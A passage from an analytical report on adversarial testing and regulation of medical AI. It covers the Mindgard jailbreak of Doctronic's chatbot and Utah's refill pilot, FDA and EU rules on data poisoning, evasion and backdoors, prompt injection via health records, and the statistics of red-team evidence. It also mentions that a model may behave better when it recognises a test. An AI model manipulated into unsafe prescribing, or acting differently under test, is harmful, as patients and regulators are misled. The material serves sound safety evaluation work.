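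Aaron Portnoy of Mindgard told Axios that systems like this were "some of the easiest things that I've broken in my entire career". The press accounts do not give the number of attempts or failures, so the attack success rate cannot be calculated from them. A few successes are enough to show that the attack is possible, though, and Doctronic does not dispute them. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle acknowledged that someone can prompt a chatbot into producing unsafe text. Mindgard's commercial interest is a better reason to doubt the findings' practical importance than to doubt that the attacks worked.

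Mindgard says it contacted Doctronic's support team on January 23 and two days later received an automated message saying the issue was resolved. It wrote again on January 27 to say that the flaws remained and that it planned to go public, and support closed the ticket again two days later. Pavelle told Axios that the company takes security research seriously and does "ongoing adversarial testing". The agreement with Utah does not list the results of such tests among the items Doctronic must report.

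### What the reply rules out

Doctronic and the state replied that Mindgard had tested the wrong system. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot*, Pavelle describes the Utah version as "structurally different". It gets the patient's drug list from medical records, renews only drugs already prescribed, and checks doses and interactions against outside databases. It passes unusual cases to a doctor, and a second AI layer monitors the conversation for risky behaviour. According to Pavelle, a user might get the chatbot to say it will triple a dose, but the rest of the software would not carry that out.

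If the software works as he describes, nobody could have used this attack to get OxyContin from the pilot at any dose, because the drug is a controlled substance and so isn't on the list. In the first phase, a doctor also has to authorise every renewal. Kearns's results support the general principle, since attacks that relied on a model's tools or data access mostly failed once he restricted them. Axios mentions that Mindgard tested the public chatbot, but its opening sentence says the researchers tricked the AI system "powering" Utah's refill bot, which goes beyond what they tested.

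The finding about the public chatbot stands. In its proposal to Utah, Doctronic wrote that its system had handled more than 14 million chats and served tens of thousands of people a day. A user who feeds the chatbot false notices mostly misleads himself, and Pavelle says the changes did not affect other users. The note is a bigger concern because a doctor may act on it. Pavelle told Axios that a licensed physician reviews every prescription nationwide before it is authorised, but physicians in the experiment with a harmful assistant often followed bad advice without noticing anything unusual.

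It remains unclear whether a patient could manipulate the pilot version into renewing a drug when it should call a doctor. The drug list and the fixed dose limit what the system can send to a pharmacy, but they do not show whether a patient should still be taking the drug. Suppose a man who takes apixaban, a blood thinner, mentions that his stools have turned black, which can be a sign of internal bleeding. His prescription is genuine, the drug is on the original list and the dose is unchanged, so his request passes those checks. A doctor should see him before he gets more, and whether that happens depends on the AI asking the right questions and acting on the answers.

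Patients can also lie to human doctors, and a doctor who is told that nothing has changed might renew the prescription. A language model differs in that added text might make it ignore a warning it has already received. Some patients would have a reason to try this, because a renewal through the pilot costs $4, according to Becker's Hospital Review, while a video visit with a Doctronic doctor costs $39.

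Pavelle also doubts that there is "a large black market for statins", the cholesterol drugs. That is fair, but the list also includes sildenafil (Viagra) and a headache remedy containing the barbiturate butalbital. Anyone who wanted these from the pilot would still need an existing prescription.

The state's assurance is narrower than the company's. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy writes on its status page for the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that the safeguards "substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users". Typical users do not try to make the system fail. The page mentions hard stops that prevent the unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances, but it does not describe an attack on the pilot version to test the other safeguards. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, told MedCity News that his company could neither prove nor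 disprove that a separate version existed.

### A test of the pilot version

An independent team could settle much of this by testing a copy of the pilot system, connected to a simulated pharmacy and with the doctor-approval step switched off. The copy would need the same model, drug list, database checks and monitoring as the real system. The team would invent perhaps 300 patients who should be referred to a doctor, for example because of bleeding, pregnancy or a recent hospital stay, and give each a matching pharmacy record.

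The team would run each case twice, first with a patient who answers honestly and then with an attacker. The attacker would control only the typed answers and the photograph, as a real patient does, and would still report the warning sign. The attacker should be able to try again after a failure, since a real patient could. The team would count only the orders that reach the simulated pharmacy, not alarming text from the chatbot. If the honest runs produced three wrong renewals and the attacked runs produced 60, the attack would account for most of the failures.

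Suppose instead that none of the 300 attacks succeeded. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of such a result would be:

$$(1-0.01)^{300} \approx 5\%$$

The team could then be fairly confident that attackers like these would succeed less than 1% of the time on similar cases. It should also try to obtain a drug that is not on the list and to change a dose. A single success at either would disprove Pavelle's claim that both are "absolutely impossible".

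Doctors' review needs its own test. The team could mix summaries from attacked conversations with ordinary ones and ask doctors to approve or reject each renewal without telling them about the attacks. This would show how much protection their review provides in the first phase, and how much Utah would lose by moving to the third.

The test would also have to change with the product. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated May 6, recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to let it retrieve their full health records. These could reveal a poor kidney test result or a new diagnosis that the pharmacy record lacks. But they would also add notes written elsewhere, and an attacker could hide instructions or false opinions in those notes if the model reads them.

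### Objections, changes and first results

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot to be suspended immediately. They wrote that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, and that they had learned of the program only after it went live. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a licensed physician reviewed every refill decision.

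That addresses the board's concern about the first phase but not later phases. The American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows they are safe. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, warned that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous". The lack of evidence matters even though, as supporters of medical AI point out, doctors may have a financial interest in keeping this work.

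Some of the doctors' criticism led to changes. In the May memorandum, the state proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and the Associated Press reported in July that a drug of this kind had been removed from the list. For apixaban and two other drugs that prevent clots, the state wanted patients to answer fixed questions about bleeding before every refill, with any "yes" referred to a doctor. These questions could also help against manipulation if ordinary software checks the answers and the language model cannot override it. The state also wanted Doctronic to withdraw terms of service that disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater.

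The memorandum is inconsistent about laboratory tests. It says full health records need not be compulsory, partly because drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring are excluded. It then proposes requiring current laboratory results for the three anti-clotting drugs and for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. It does not propose an adversarial test.

The state published results from the first five months in May. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives them as percentages, which work out roughly as follows for every 100 requests:

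| AI's decision | Requests | First doctor agreed | First doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 72 | 66 | 6 |
| Pass to a doctor | 28 | 19 | 9 |

When the first doctor wanted more information before a renewal, a second doctor looked at the case. The first doctor alone approved 91% of the AI's renewals, and 97% had approval from at least one of the two. Both figures are below the 98% that Utah requires of Legion, though the two pilots may count agreement differently. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. According to the status page, written about three months after the launch, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported any serious safety incidents to the state. Doctronic analyzed the disagreements using a published risk scale and rated them "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst.

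These results are much more relevant to renewals than the urgent-care study was, but they reveal little about manipulation. The doctors judged each renewal using the information the AI had gathered. If a patient had manipulated the conversation to keep a warning sign out of the summary, the doctor could have approved the renewal in good faith, and the case would have counted as agreement.

When doctors disagreed with the AI's decision to call for help, they thought it was too cautious. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more requests. That might raise its agreement with doctors on ordinary cases, but it could also make the system easier to manipulate into approving a renewal, so any attack test would have to be repeated afterwards.

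Federal regulators have so far left the pilot to Utah. In January, the FDA declined to comment, saying the matter was outside its purview, according to a Politico report cited by Becker's Hospital Review. In July, an FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

About seven months after the announcement, the pilot was still in its first phase, and the state had started an independent review and formed a working group with the medical board. Fierce Healthcare does not describe the review as adversarial, and nobody appears to have published a test of the pilot version under deliberate attack. Fierce Healthcare reports that doctors will check only 10% of cases in the second phase, but the signed agreement requires them to check every renewal for the next 1,000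 patients. The agreement expires in late October 2026 unless the state extends it.

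## What regulators ask for before approval

The FDA has not authorised Doctronic's chatbot, and Utah's agreement with the company did not require anyone to test the chatbot by attacking it. A company seeking FDA permission to sell an X-ray classifier faces stricter rules. It has to explain how it will keep the product secure, but the law doesn't require it to measure how often an attacker could make the classifier give a wrong diagnosis. European law comes closer to requiring this, but the relevant provisions will not apply to medical devices until August 2028 at the earliest.

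### The American statute

In December 2022, Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The text, in the U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, applies to any "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet, and has features an attacker might exploit. Anyone who wants to sell such a device must:

- submit a plan for finding, fixing and disclosing vulnerabilities after the device is on sale
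- maintain processes that give "a reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are cybersecure", and issue patches
- list the device's software components, including commercial and open-source ones.

These duties took effect on March 29, 2023. According to *It's the Law Now* (Won and Shapiro, 2023), the FDA was to add them that October to its "refuse to accept" checklist, which would let it turn away an incomplete application before reviewing it.

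The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) interprets internet access broadly enough to include any device with a USB port, even if the manufacturer never meant anyone to connect it. An X-ray classifier that receives films over a hospital network clearly qualifies.

"Reasonable assurance" is broad enough for the FDA to ask about poisoned data, altered inputs and specific tests, although none of the three duties mentions them. The statute also lets the health secretary add requirements by regulation, so the government could make attack tests compulsory for connected devices without a new law. The FDA notes that it has no obligation to issue such a regulation.

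### What the FDA recommends

*Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, issued on February 3, 2026, is the FDA's current guidance on the security information that companies should submit. It is not binding, and "should" in FDA guidance means a suggestion. But companies have good reason to follow it, because the agency can refuse to clear a device whose security it doubts. In one of the guidance's examples, alarm software for a nursing station lacks encryption against a newly discovered threat. If the company could not supply adequate data, the FDA would probably find the software not equivalent to the older product it was compared with, and would not clear it.

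Some of the guidance's reasoning resembles the worst-case thinking behind robust accuracy. FDA staff write that an attacker can seek out a software fault that may look harmless because clinicians rarely encounter it, and trigger it continuously. The agency therefore wants a security risk assessment separate from the ordinary safety assessment.

The recommended tests include feeding the product malformed and unexpected inputs, scanning it for known vulnerabilities, and penetration testing, in which testers try to break into it. The penetration test report should describe the testers' independence and expertise, the scope, length and methods of the test, and the findings. Companies should test again at regular intervals after release, for example every year. These recommendations would apply to an infusion pump as well as to an AI model, and neither poisoned training data nor inputs designed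 to fool a model appear in the list of tests.

The FDA names both data poisoning and model evasion in a separate draft document, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which was still labeled "Not for implementation" in July 2026. The FDA describes data poisoning as "deliberately injecting inauthentic or maliciously modified data". In model evasion, attackers "intentionally craft or modify input samples to deceive models". The list of threats is open-ended but does not mention prompt injection.

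Under the draft, companies should explain why their security tests suit the model's risks. They should at least carry out penetration testing and fuzz testing, which feeds a program malformed input. A fuzz test can easily miss a pixel attack because the altered film is a valid image file, and the program returns the wrong diagnosis without crashing or reporting an error. Penetration testers could attack the model itself, but they could also satisfy the draft's wording by testing only passwords and network connections.

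The draft recommends that companies "consider" adversarial training to prevent evasion, and that they explain how they handled any loss of accuracy it caused. It also recommends strict checks that input data fit the expected patterns. The security section does not recommend reporting robust accuracy or an attack success rate. The draft is far more specific about ordinary validation. It recommends breaking down results by sex, age, race, hospital and scanner, and suggests that data from at least three geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate.

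The FDA has only begun to ask how it should regulate generative AI in medical devices. On August 18, 2026, it announced a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (FDA, 2026). The paper poses 26 questions and, as *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out, is neither draft nor final guidance. Its main proposal, as the law firm Katten describes it, is a "competency assessment" modelled on the training of physicians, in which a product would first take benchmark tests and then have its performance confirmed in clinical use. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that the paper describes several ways to test these products but doesn't specify how much scrutiny each level of risk would receive. An assessment that used only ordinary questions and cases would have the same weakness as the medical exams that poisoned models passed.

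### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

In the European Union, an X-ray classifier must satisfy the Medical Device Regulation, which requires companies to protect software against unauthorised access. It also requires a notified body, an independent organisation, to check most diagnostic software before it goes on sale. The AI Act, a newer law that covers many industries, classifies AI as high-risk if it is, or is part of, a medical device that needs this check. The notified body then assesses compliance with both laws together.

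Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle. They must also resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance. Companies must take technical measures, "where appropriate", against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and inputs designed to cause model errors.

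Unlike the FDA's draft, this will be legally binding, but the word "appropriate" leaves much to the company and the notified body. Article 15 sets no minimum robust accuracy and names no attack that a company must test. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" also may not cover a dermatologist who alters his own patients' images to justify surgery, because he is an authorised user of the software.

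Article 13 may do more to reveal weaknesses, because it requires the instructions for use to include the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the company tested the system. A hospital could then at least ask what "robustness" meant in that test.

These duties were due to reach medical devices in August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, to August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Devices already on sale by then are exempt unless the manufacturer significantly changes their design. The European Commission also proposed in December 2025 to move medical devices to a part of the AI Act where Article 15 would not apply to them directly, so the duties may not take effect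 for these devices in 2028 either.

| Text | Legal status | Names poisoning and evasion? | Security tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B | Binding since March 2023 | No | None named |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance, 2026 | Recommendation | Not in its list of tests | Malformed inputs, vulnerability scans, penetration testing |
| FDA guidance on AI devices, 2025 | Draft | Yes | Fuzz and penetration testing at a minimum |
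| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding on devices from August 2028 | Yes | None named |

### The file for one X-ray classifier

Suppose the company with the pneumothorax classifier applies to the FDA today and follows both the final guidance and the draft. The table shows how its application would deal with four attacks.

| Attack | What the file should cover | What it could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder alters films on the hospital network | A threat model that includes a hostile network, and checks that films are authentic | How altered films change the diagnosis |
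| A clinician alters a film before submitting it | Evasion as a risk, and the controls chosen | Robust accuracy |
| Someone plants false films in the training data | Checks on the data and controls on access | A trial with deliberately poisoned data |
| A public network used as the starting point has a backdoor | The software components and their known flaws | A search for hidden triggers |

Regulators' guidance best covers the first attack, tampering with scans as they cross a hospital's network. The FDA recommends that companies assume an adversary controls that network and can "alter, drop, and replay packets", as Mirsky and colleagues did when they intercepted CT scans. The agency also wants devices to verify that information comes from a trusted source and that nobody changed it in transit, which digital signatures can do.

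Signatures do not stop the second attack, because the clinician changes the film before anyone signs it. If the company followed the draft, it would have to address this risk, but it could do so by describing its input checks and explaining why it decided against adversarial training. The draft recommends documenting clean accuracy in great detail but does not explicitly recommend documenting robust accuracy, which was zero for the classifier Finlayson and colleagues built. An FDA reviewer could still ask for robust accuracy.

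For the third attack, the draft suggests cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a file. If the file changes, so does its code. A hash can show that nobody has altered a film since the company stored it, but not that the film or its label was genuine when it arrived.

A backdoor in a publicly available neural network is hard to detect from the paperwork for a product that uses it. The list of software components might name the network, and scanners can check those components against databases of known flaws. But the backdoor is in the network's parameters, not its code, so neither step is likely to reveal it.

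Retraining could create a further gap. The FDA's 2026 guidance lists changes that are generally unlikely to affect security and so need less documentation. One is "a change to an algorithm without change to architecture/software structure/connectivity", which might include retraining a classifier to give it new parameters but keeping the same design. Yet new parameters can change how a network responds to an attack, and new training data can be poisoned. The FDA says it will consider known security concerns whatever the type of change, but a newly planted backdoor would not be a known concern.

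### What approved devices disclose

*How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) examined the public summaries of 130 AI devices that the FDA had cleared. Companies had evaluated 126 of them only retrospectively, on cases collected in the past. This makes it harder to judge how a device works in a clinic, but it has little bearing on attacks, since an attack test would normally use stored cases too. According to Mondaq, the FDA noted in a later request for public comment that companies evaluate many AI devices mainly through retrospective testing or static benchmarks.

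Nobody appears to have published a 2025 or 2026 count of devices whose summaries report an attack on the model. Even a count of zero would not show that companies skipped such tests, because they may leave trade secrets and confidential commercial information out of the summary. A company could have attacked its model and shown the results to the FDA without publishing them.

The draft guidance would do little to change this. The FDA recommends that the public summary describe the model type and its limitations, the size and source of the datasets, patient demographics, the statistical uncertainty of predictions, and the plan for updates. The list does not include attack results. A hospital comparing two approved classifiers could learn which had the more diverse test patients, but probably not which was easier to fool.

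### Products that never reach the reviewers

The FDA's rules apply only to medical devices, and much medical software doesn't count as one. American law excludes decision-support software from that category if it meets four conditions, which the FDA reinterpreted on January 6, 2026. According to Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*, the software must not analyze medical images or signals, must work with ordinary medical information, must support a health professional with recommendations, and must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation.

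The X-ray classifier fails the first condition, so it remains a device. A language model that reads a patient's notes and suggests treatments to a doctor might meet all four. The FDA also says it does not intend to enforce device rules against some software that technically falls under them. Mondaq's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* gives examples, including software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's history and software that summarizes a radiologist's findings. Both read text that an attacker could alter, and the summary tool could be a target for prompt injection.

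When deciding whether software merely supported a professional, the FDA formerly also considered whether the decision was urgent and the risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer too readily. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) reports that the new guidance drops the discussion of both. This is hard to reconcile with the experiment by Barrit and colleagues, in which physicians often followed a harmful assistant even though they could review the facts of each case. The exclusion treats that ability as a safeguard, but it was a weak safeguard in the experiment.

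Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products* predicts that companies will be able to offer more AI decision support without FDA review. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, although consumer tools were multiplying. So the language models most exposed to prompt injection are mostly products the FDA has never examined. The rules described above mainly govern image classifiers and similar software.

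Software for general wellness, such as many sleep and fitness trackers, also falls outside device review. The decision-support exclusion covers only tools for professionals, so a chatbot that advises patients directly does not qualify for it.

### Whether attack tests should be compulsory

The main argument for requiring companies to test their models against deliberate attack is that nobody else can find the weaknesses in time. Validation does not reveal them, clinicians often miss their effects, and a hospital usually cannot inspect the model. The company has the parameters, the training data and the engineers. If testing is optional, a company that looks for weaknesses may end up with worse figures than a competitor that does not.

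In its 2026 guidance on device security, the FDA tells companies that they cannot estimate the likelihood of a security incident from historical data and should instead assess how easily someone could exploit a weakness. The same reasoning answers the objection that there is little evidence of anyone attacking medical AI in practice, since it would be odd to hold the model to a different standard than the software around it.

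The objection about cost is stronger for expert labour than for computing. Suppose the company trained its classifier by going through 50,000 films 20 times, which takes a million gradient calculations. A 20-step attack on 2,000 test films would take 40,000, or 4% as many. The computing was also cheap for Pan and colleagues' attack on exam questions. Expert labour is expensive because someone has to decide what a realistic attacker could do, design attacks that get around any defences, and have clinicians judge which wrong answers matter. A small company may struggle to pay for that, and would have to repeat some of it after each update.

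Industry groups also worry about delay. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), sent to the agency on October 19, warns that a poorly calibrated framework could keep useful tools from patients, discourage investment and give foreign competitors an advantage. The warning covers errors "in either direction", so it is not simply an argument for weaker rules. Still, if a classifier finds collapsed lungs that tired doctors miss, every month of delay for extra testing leaves some patients undiagnosed.

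Fixed tests also go out of date quickly. Companies could train their models to resist whatever attacks a regulator listed, and adaptive attacks might still succeed. Regulators are also slow. The AI device guidance was still a draft a year and a half after publication. These are strong reasons not to write particular attacks into law, but much weaker reasons not to impose a general duty to search for failures with current methods, which is roughly how the FDA already treats penetration testing.

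Setting the pass mark is the hardest problem, because a regulator would have to choose both the size of the permitted changes and the accuracy that must survive them. A bad choice could hurt ordinary patients. A rule requiring 50% robust accuracy would reject the standard network that Mouton and colleagues trained on tissue images and accept their adversarially trained one, which was less accurate on unaltered images. If every class of tissue were equally common, the approved network would misread about 125 more of every 1,000 unaltered images than the rejected one. That loss of accuracy would outweigh the added protection at a hospital that rarely faces tampering and could catch most of it with signatures.

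A regulator could avoid this by requiring companies to run the test and publish the results, without setting one required score for every product. The company would report what the attacker was allowed to do, how often the attack succeeded and what harm would follow, and reviewers would weigh those results against the product's benefits. A classifier that advises a radiologist could then be allowed a lower robust accuracy than one that automatically approves payment for surgery. But a company could choose a weak attack and publish a reassuring number. To prevent this, reviewers could require independent testers, as the FDA says may be necessary for some penetration tests.

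Such a rule would still not cover software that avoids device review, and it might encourage companies to design products that qualify for an exclusion. The FDA has also shown little sign of moving toward one. In January 2026 Marty Makary, then its commissioner, described plans to eliminate at least half of its guidance on software and digital health.

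## How much a passed test can prove

Suppose regulators required companies to attack their own products, and one company reported that all 300 of its attacks had failed. Reviewers would still have to decide how much that proves. Statisticians have a simple way to interpret 300 ordinary cases without an error, but it can be badly misleading when applied to failed attacks.

### No failures in 300 cases

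In the 1990s, some surgeons claimed no deaths or even complications in their series of keyhole operations. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them that this did not make the risk zero. If a complication has not occurred in *n* patients, and *n* is above 30, its true probability could still be as high as about 3/*n*. This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand described in 1983.

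The rule follows from a short calculation. If a program fails in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that *n* independent cases all go well is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The upper 95% limit is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With no failures in 300 cases, the limit is 1%, and with none in 3,000, it is 0.1%. Even a 1% failure rate could mean that a chatbot gives dangerous advice to 100 of every 10,000 patients.

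In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applied this reasoning to safety tests of AI models. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, the laboratory of a security firm that may gain if customers want more testing. But the mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and readers can check it themselves.

Kaur warns that test cases may not be independent. Testers often write many cases from a few templates, and a program that handles one version of a case will probably handle the others. Suppose the 300 cases are really 30 stories with ten variants each, and results within a story have a correlation of 0.1. The standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.9. The test is then equivalent to about 158 independent cases, and the limit rises from 1% to about 1.9%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends reporting an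 interval calculated by modeling the clustering directly.

Testers also need to be clear about what they are counting. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic used 328 prompts and reported that four had produced a harmful response, which implies a rate between 0.33% and 3.09% per prompt. But Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt, and did not report what share of the 1,640 responses were harmful. That is the rate that matters to users, because they receive individual responses.

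### Why the limit does not cover an attacker

The rule of three applies only if future cases resemble the test cases, as next year's surgical patients resemble this year's. An attacker chooses cases instead of drawing them at random. If a chatbot fails only on a rare phrase, such as the trigger of a backdoored model, 300 ordinary messages will almost certainly show no failures. The 1% limit will be correct for ordinary messages, but an attacker who discovers the phrase will succeed every time.

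Kaur argues more generally that, without an assumption linking the test cases to the cases in real use, a test with no failures places no upper limit on the failure rate in use. An attacker could send only harmful inputs that the testers almost never try.

Testing with a collection of known attacks does not solve this problem, because the collection samples past attacks and the next attacker may try something different. Kaur compared two widely used collections of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This shows only that the collections do not represent ordinary use, which their makers never intended them to do. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so it is hard to say how well the prompts represent those.

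Nasr and colleagues showed that a defence can do well against known attacks and still fail against attacks adapted to it. They tested one defence that marks the trusted text in a model's input and another that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time. When the researchers used a search that adapted to each defence, the success rate rose above 95% for both. People in a red-teaming competition also found 265 successful attacks on the first defence and 178 on the second. Even a narrow confidence interval around the 1% would not have predicted how often an adaptive attacker would succeed.

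### What a failed attack is worth

A failed attack can still be evidence of safety. Kaur measures its value by comparing how often the same attack would succeed against an unsafe system and against an acceptable one. Call these the two elicitation rates: *q*₁ is the probability that the attack produces harm from an unsafe system, and *q*₀ is the probability that it does so from an acceptable system. An acceptable system need not be perfect, so *q*₀ can be above zero. If the attack fails, the odds that the system is unsafe are multiplied by:

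$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}$$

Suppose a team of skilled attackers would beat 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If they fail, the odds that the system is unsafe are multiplied by 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. A reviewer who had thought the system equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable should now put the probability that it is unsafe at 10%. Kaur expresses the change in bits, where each bit of evidence for safety halves the odds that the system is unsafe, so a reduction to one ninth is 3.17 bits.

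An ordinary set of test prompts would need to be very large to provide 3.17 bits of evidence about rare failures. If unsafe systems fail on one prompt in 1,000 and acceptable ones fail half as often, a system would have to pass roughly 4,400 prompts in a row to provide that much.

But a team that beats nearly every system provides little evidence when it fails:

| Beats unsafe systems | Beats acceptable systems | Odds of danger after one failed campaign | Evidence for safety |
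|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | One ninth of before | 3.17 bits |
| 90% | 85% | Two thirds of before | 0.58 bits |
| 90% | 90% | Unchanged | 0 bits |

The attack beats unsafe systems equally often in all three rows, so a reviewer cannot tell from that rate alone what a failed attack means. Kaur chose these rates for illustration, and they do not describe any published attack.

A trial is a whole campaign of attack, so an expert who tries 100 prompts, writing each in response to the last answer, has run only one trial. A second trial requires someone else to start from the beginning without seeing the expert's notes. For the same reason, the 1% limit in the test proposed for Utah's prescription chatbot holds only if the attackers do not carry lessons from one case to the next.

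How many failed campaigns are enough depends on how harmful a wrong decision would be. Suppose a regulator thinks that approving an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and starts with even odds that the system is unsafe. Those odds must fall to 1 to 100 before approval. Two failed campaigns at Kaur's favourable rates would lower them only to 1 to 81, so the regulator would need a third, which would lower them to 1 to 729.

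Combining campaigns this way soon produces too much confidence, because the teams may all overlook the same weakness. Five failed campaigns would lower the odds that the system is unsafe to 1 in 59,049. But suppose 5% of unsafe systems have a flaw that no team of this kind would look for, and the overall success rate against unsafe systems is still 90%. Those systems survive every campaign, so five failed campaigns lower the odds only to about one twelfth, barely below the one ninth from a single campaign. A team with a different background would add more evidence than another team with the same training.

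The rates are also hard to measure. To estimate *q*₁, testers must run the same attack on a positive control, a reference system that they know to be unsafe. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never report how often their attacks succeed against them. Estimating *q*₀ is harder still, because it requires a system that everyone already accepts as safe enough. The control can also mislead if the real system recognises tests and behaves better during them.

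### Tests that nearly every model fails

Some tests have the opposite problem, such as the reworded exam questions on which language models failed 94% of the time. Failing such a test is only weak evidence that a system is unsafe, though passing it could be quite informative. Suppose an attack succeeds against 99% of unsafe systems and 94% of acceptable ones. If it succeeds against a given system, the odds that the system is unsafe rise by a factor of only 0.99/0.94, or about 1.05. If it fails, those odds drop to a sixth of what they were.

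All the models in the exam study may still have been unacceptable, in which case a test that failed them all was working properly. To find out, researchers would need to give the reworded exam to people whose competence they have established in another way, such as doctors. If the doctors also failed on nearly every question, the test would be a poor measure of fitness for medical work, but if they failed on one question in ten, the models' results would look much worse.

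A successful attack is useful to the developer because it proves that the system can produce the harmful answer, a possibility that no number of clean results can rule out, and gives engineers something specific to fix.

### Choices that change the result

Two teams can test the same system and report very different success rates because they made different assumptions about the attacker, such as how much access and computing power the attacker has. Even among black-box attackers, Nasr and colleagues distinguish between those who see the probabilities behind a system's answers and those who see only the answers. They also allow the attacker a great deal of computing power, and they consider a defence insecure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. A fraudster might give up much sooner, so a test that allows less computing power can still be useful if the report states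 how much it allowed.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) states the limits on its attacker unusually clearly. The attacker may alter a pop-up window and the web pages under his control, but not the user's task, the AI model or the defence. In one version of the test, he may query the defended system for up to ten rounds. In another, he must reuse pages prepared against a different system and may not query the target.

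For image classifiers, the scoring method matters as much as the attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 16 earlier studies. Each had used only one collection of X-rays, and only five had tested an attacker without full access to the model. Ghamizi and colleagues then attacked classifiers trained on several collections and scored them in two ways. The stricter score checks only the top label. Because an X-ray can show several diseases, the other score measures how much the model's top three labels overlap with the top three correct ones.

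They also tried an attack that takes some account of clinical risk by pushing the classifier towards diseases that rarely occur together with the patient's real one. The table shows the scores after both attacks for three of the classifiers, named after the X-rays they were trained on.

| Attack and scoring | NIH | PadChest | Three collections combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error, top label | 13.78% | 8.25% | 4.78% |
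| Any error, top three labels | 21.41% | 34.94% | 32.12% |
| Risky error, top label | 2.69% | 0.19% | 3.00% |
| Risky error, top three labels | 12.43% | 16.50% | 11.12% |

A hospital choosing the most robust of these three classifiers would pick a different one depending on which row it used. The row for risky errors is also an imperfect guide to harm, because two diseases that rarely occur together can still need similar treatment. A better measure would be based on clinicians' judgments of what would happen to a patient who received the wrong diagnosis.

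When Ghamizi and colleagues raised the limit on changes to each pixel from 0.5/255 to 4/255, the top-three score fell from 34.56% to 13%, as expected, but the top-label score rose from 3.84% to 8.06%. As with the COVID-19 classifier, this rise cannot reflect true robustness. The researchers suspected that 25 steps were too few to search the larger space of permitted changes.

These results also lack a control, because the tables do not give scores for unaltered films on the same measures. Attacks computed on other classifiers left the NIH classifier with a top-label score of about 15.7%, close to the 13.78% after an attack computed on the classifier itself. Bortsova and colleagues found that attacks computed on a substitute usually do much less damage. The scores may therefore have been low before any attack, and it is unclear how much of the failure the attacks caused.

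With language models, testers first have to decide what counts as a harmful answer. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. The researchers then had eight automated judges from this literature score the same 1,040 answers from two older open models. Depending on the judge and the model, the attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One judge rated answers from 1 to 5. With that judge, the attack success rate was 4.6% if ratings of 3 or more counted as success and 1.3% if only a 5 did.

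The choice of judge could even reverse a comparison. With one judge, the older model appeared more vulnerable than the newer one (4.4% versus 1.9%), but with another it appeared less vulnerable (3.5% versus 7.7%). A human reader found almost no difference. The second judge had mostly been flagging refusals because they mentioned the bombs or weapons in the request.

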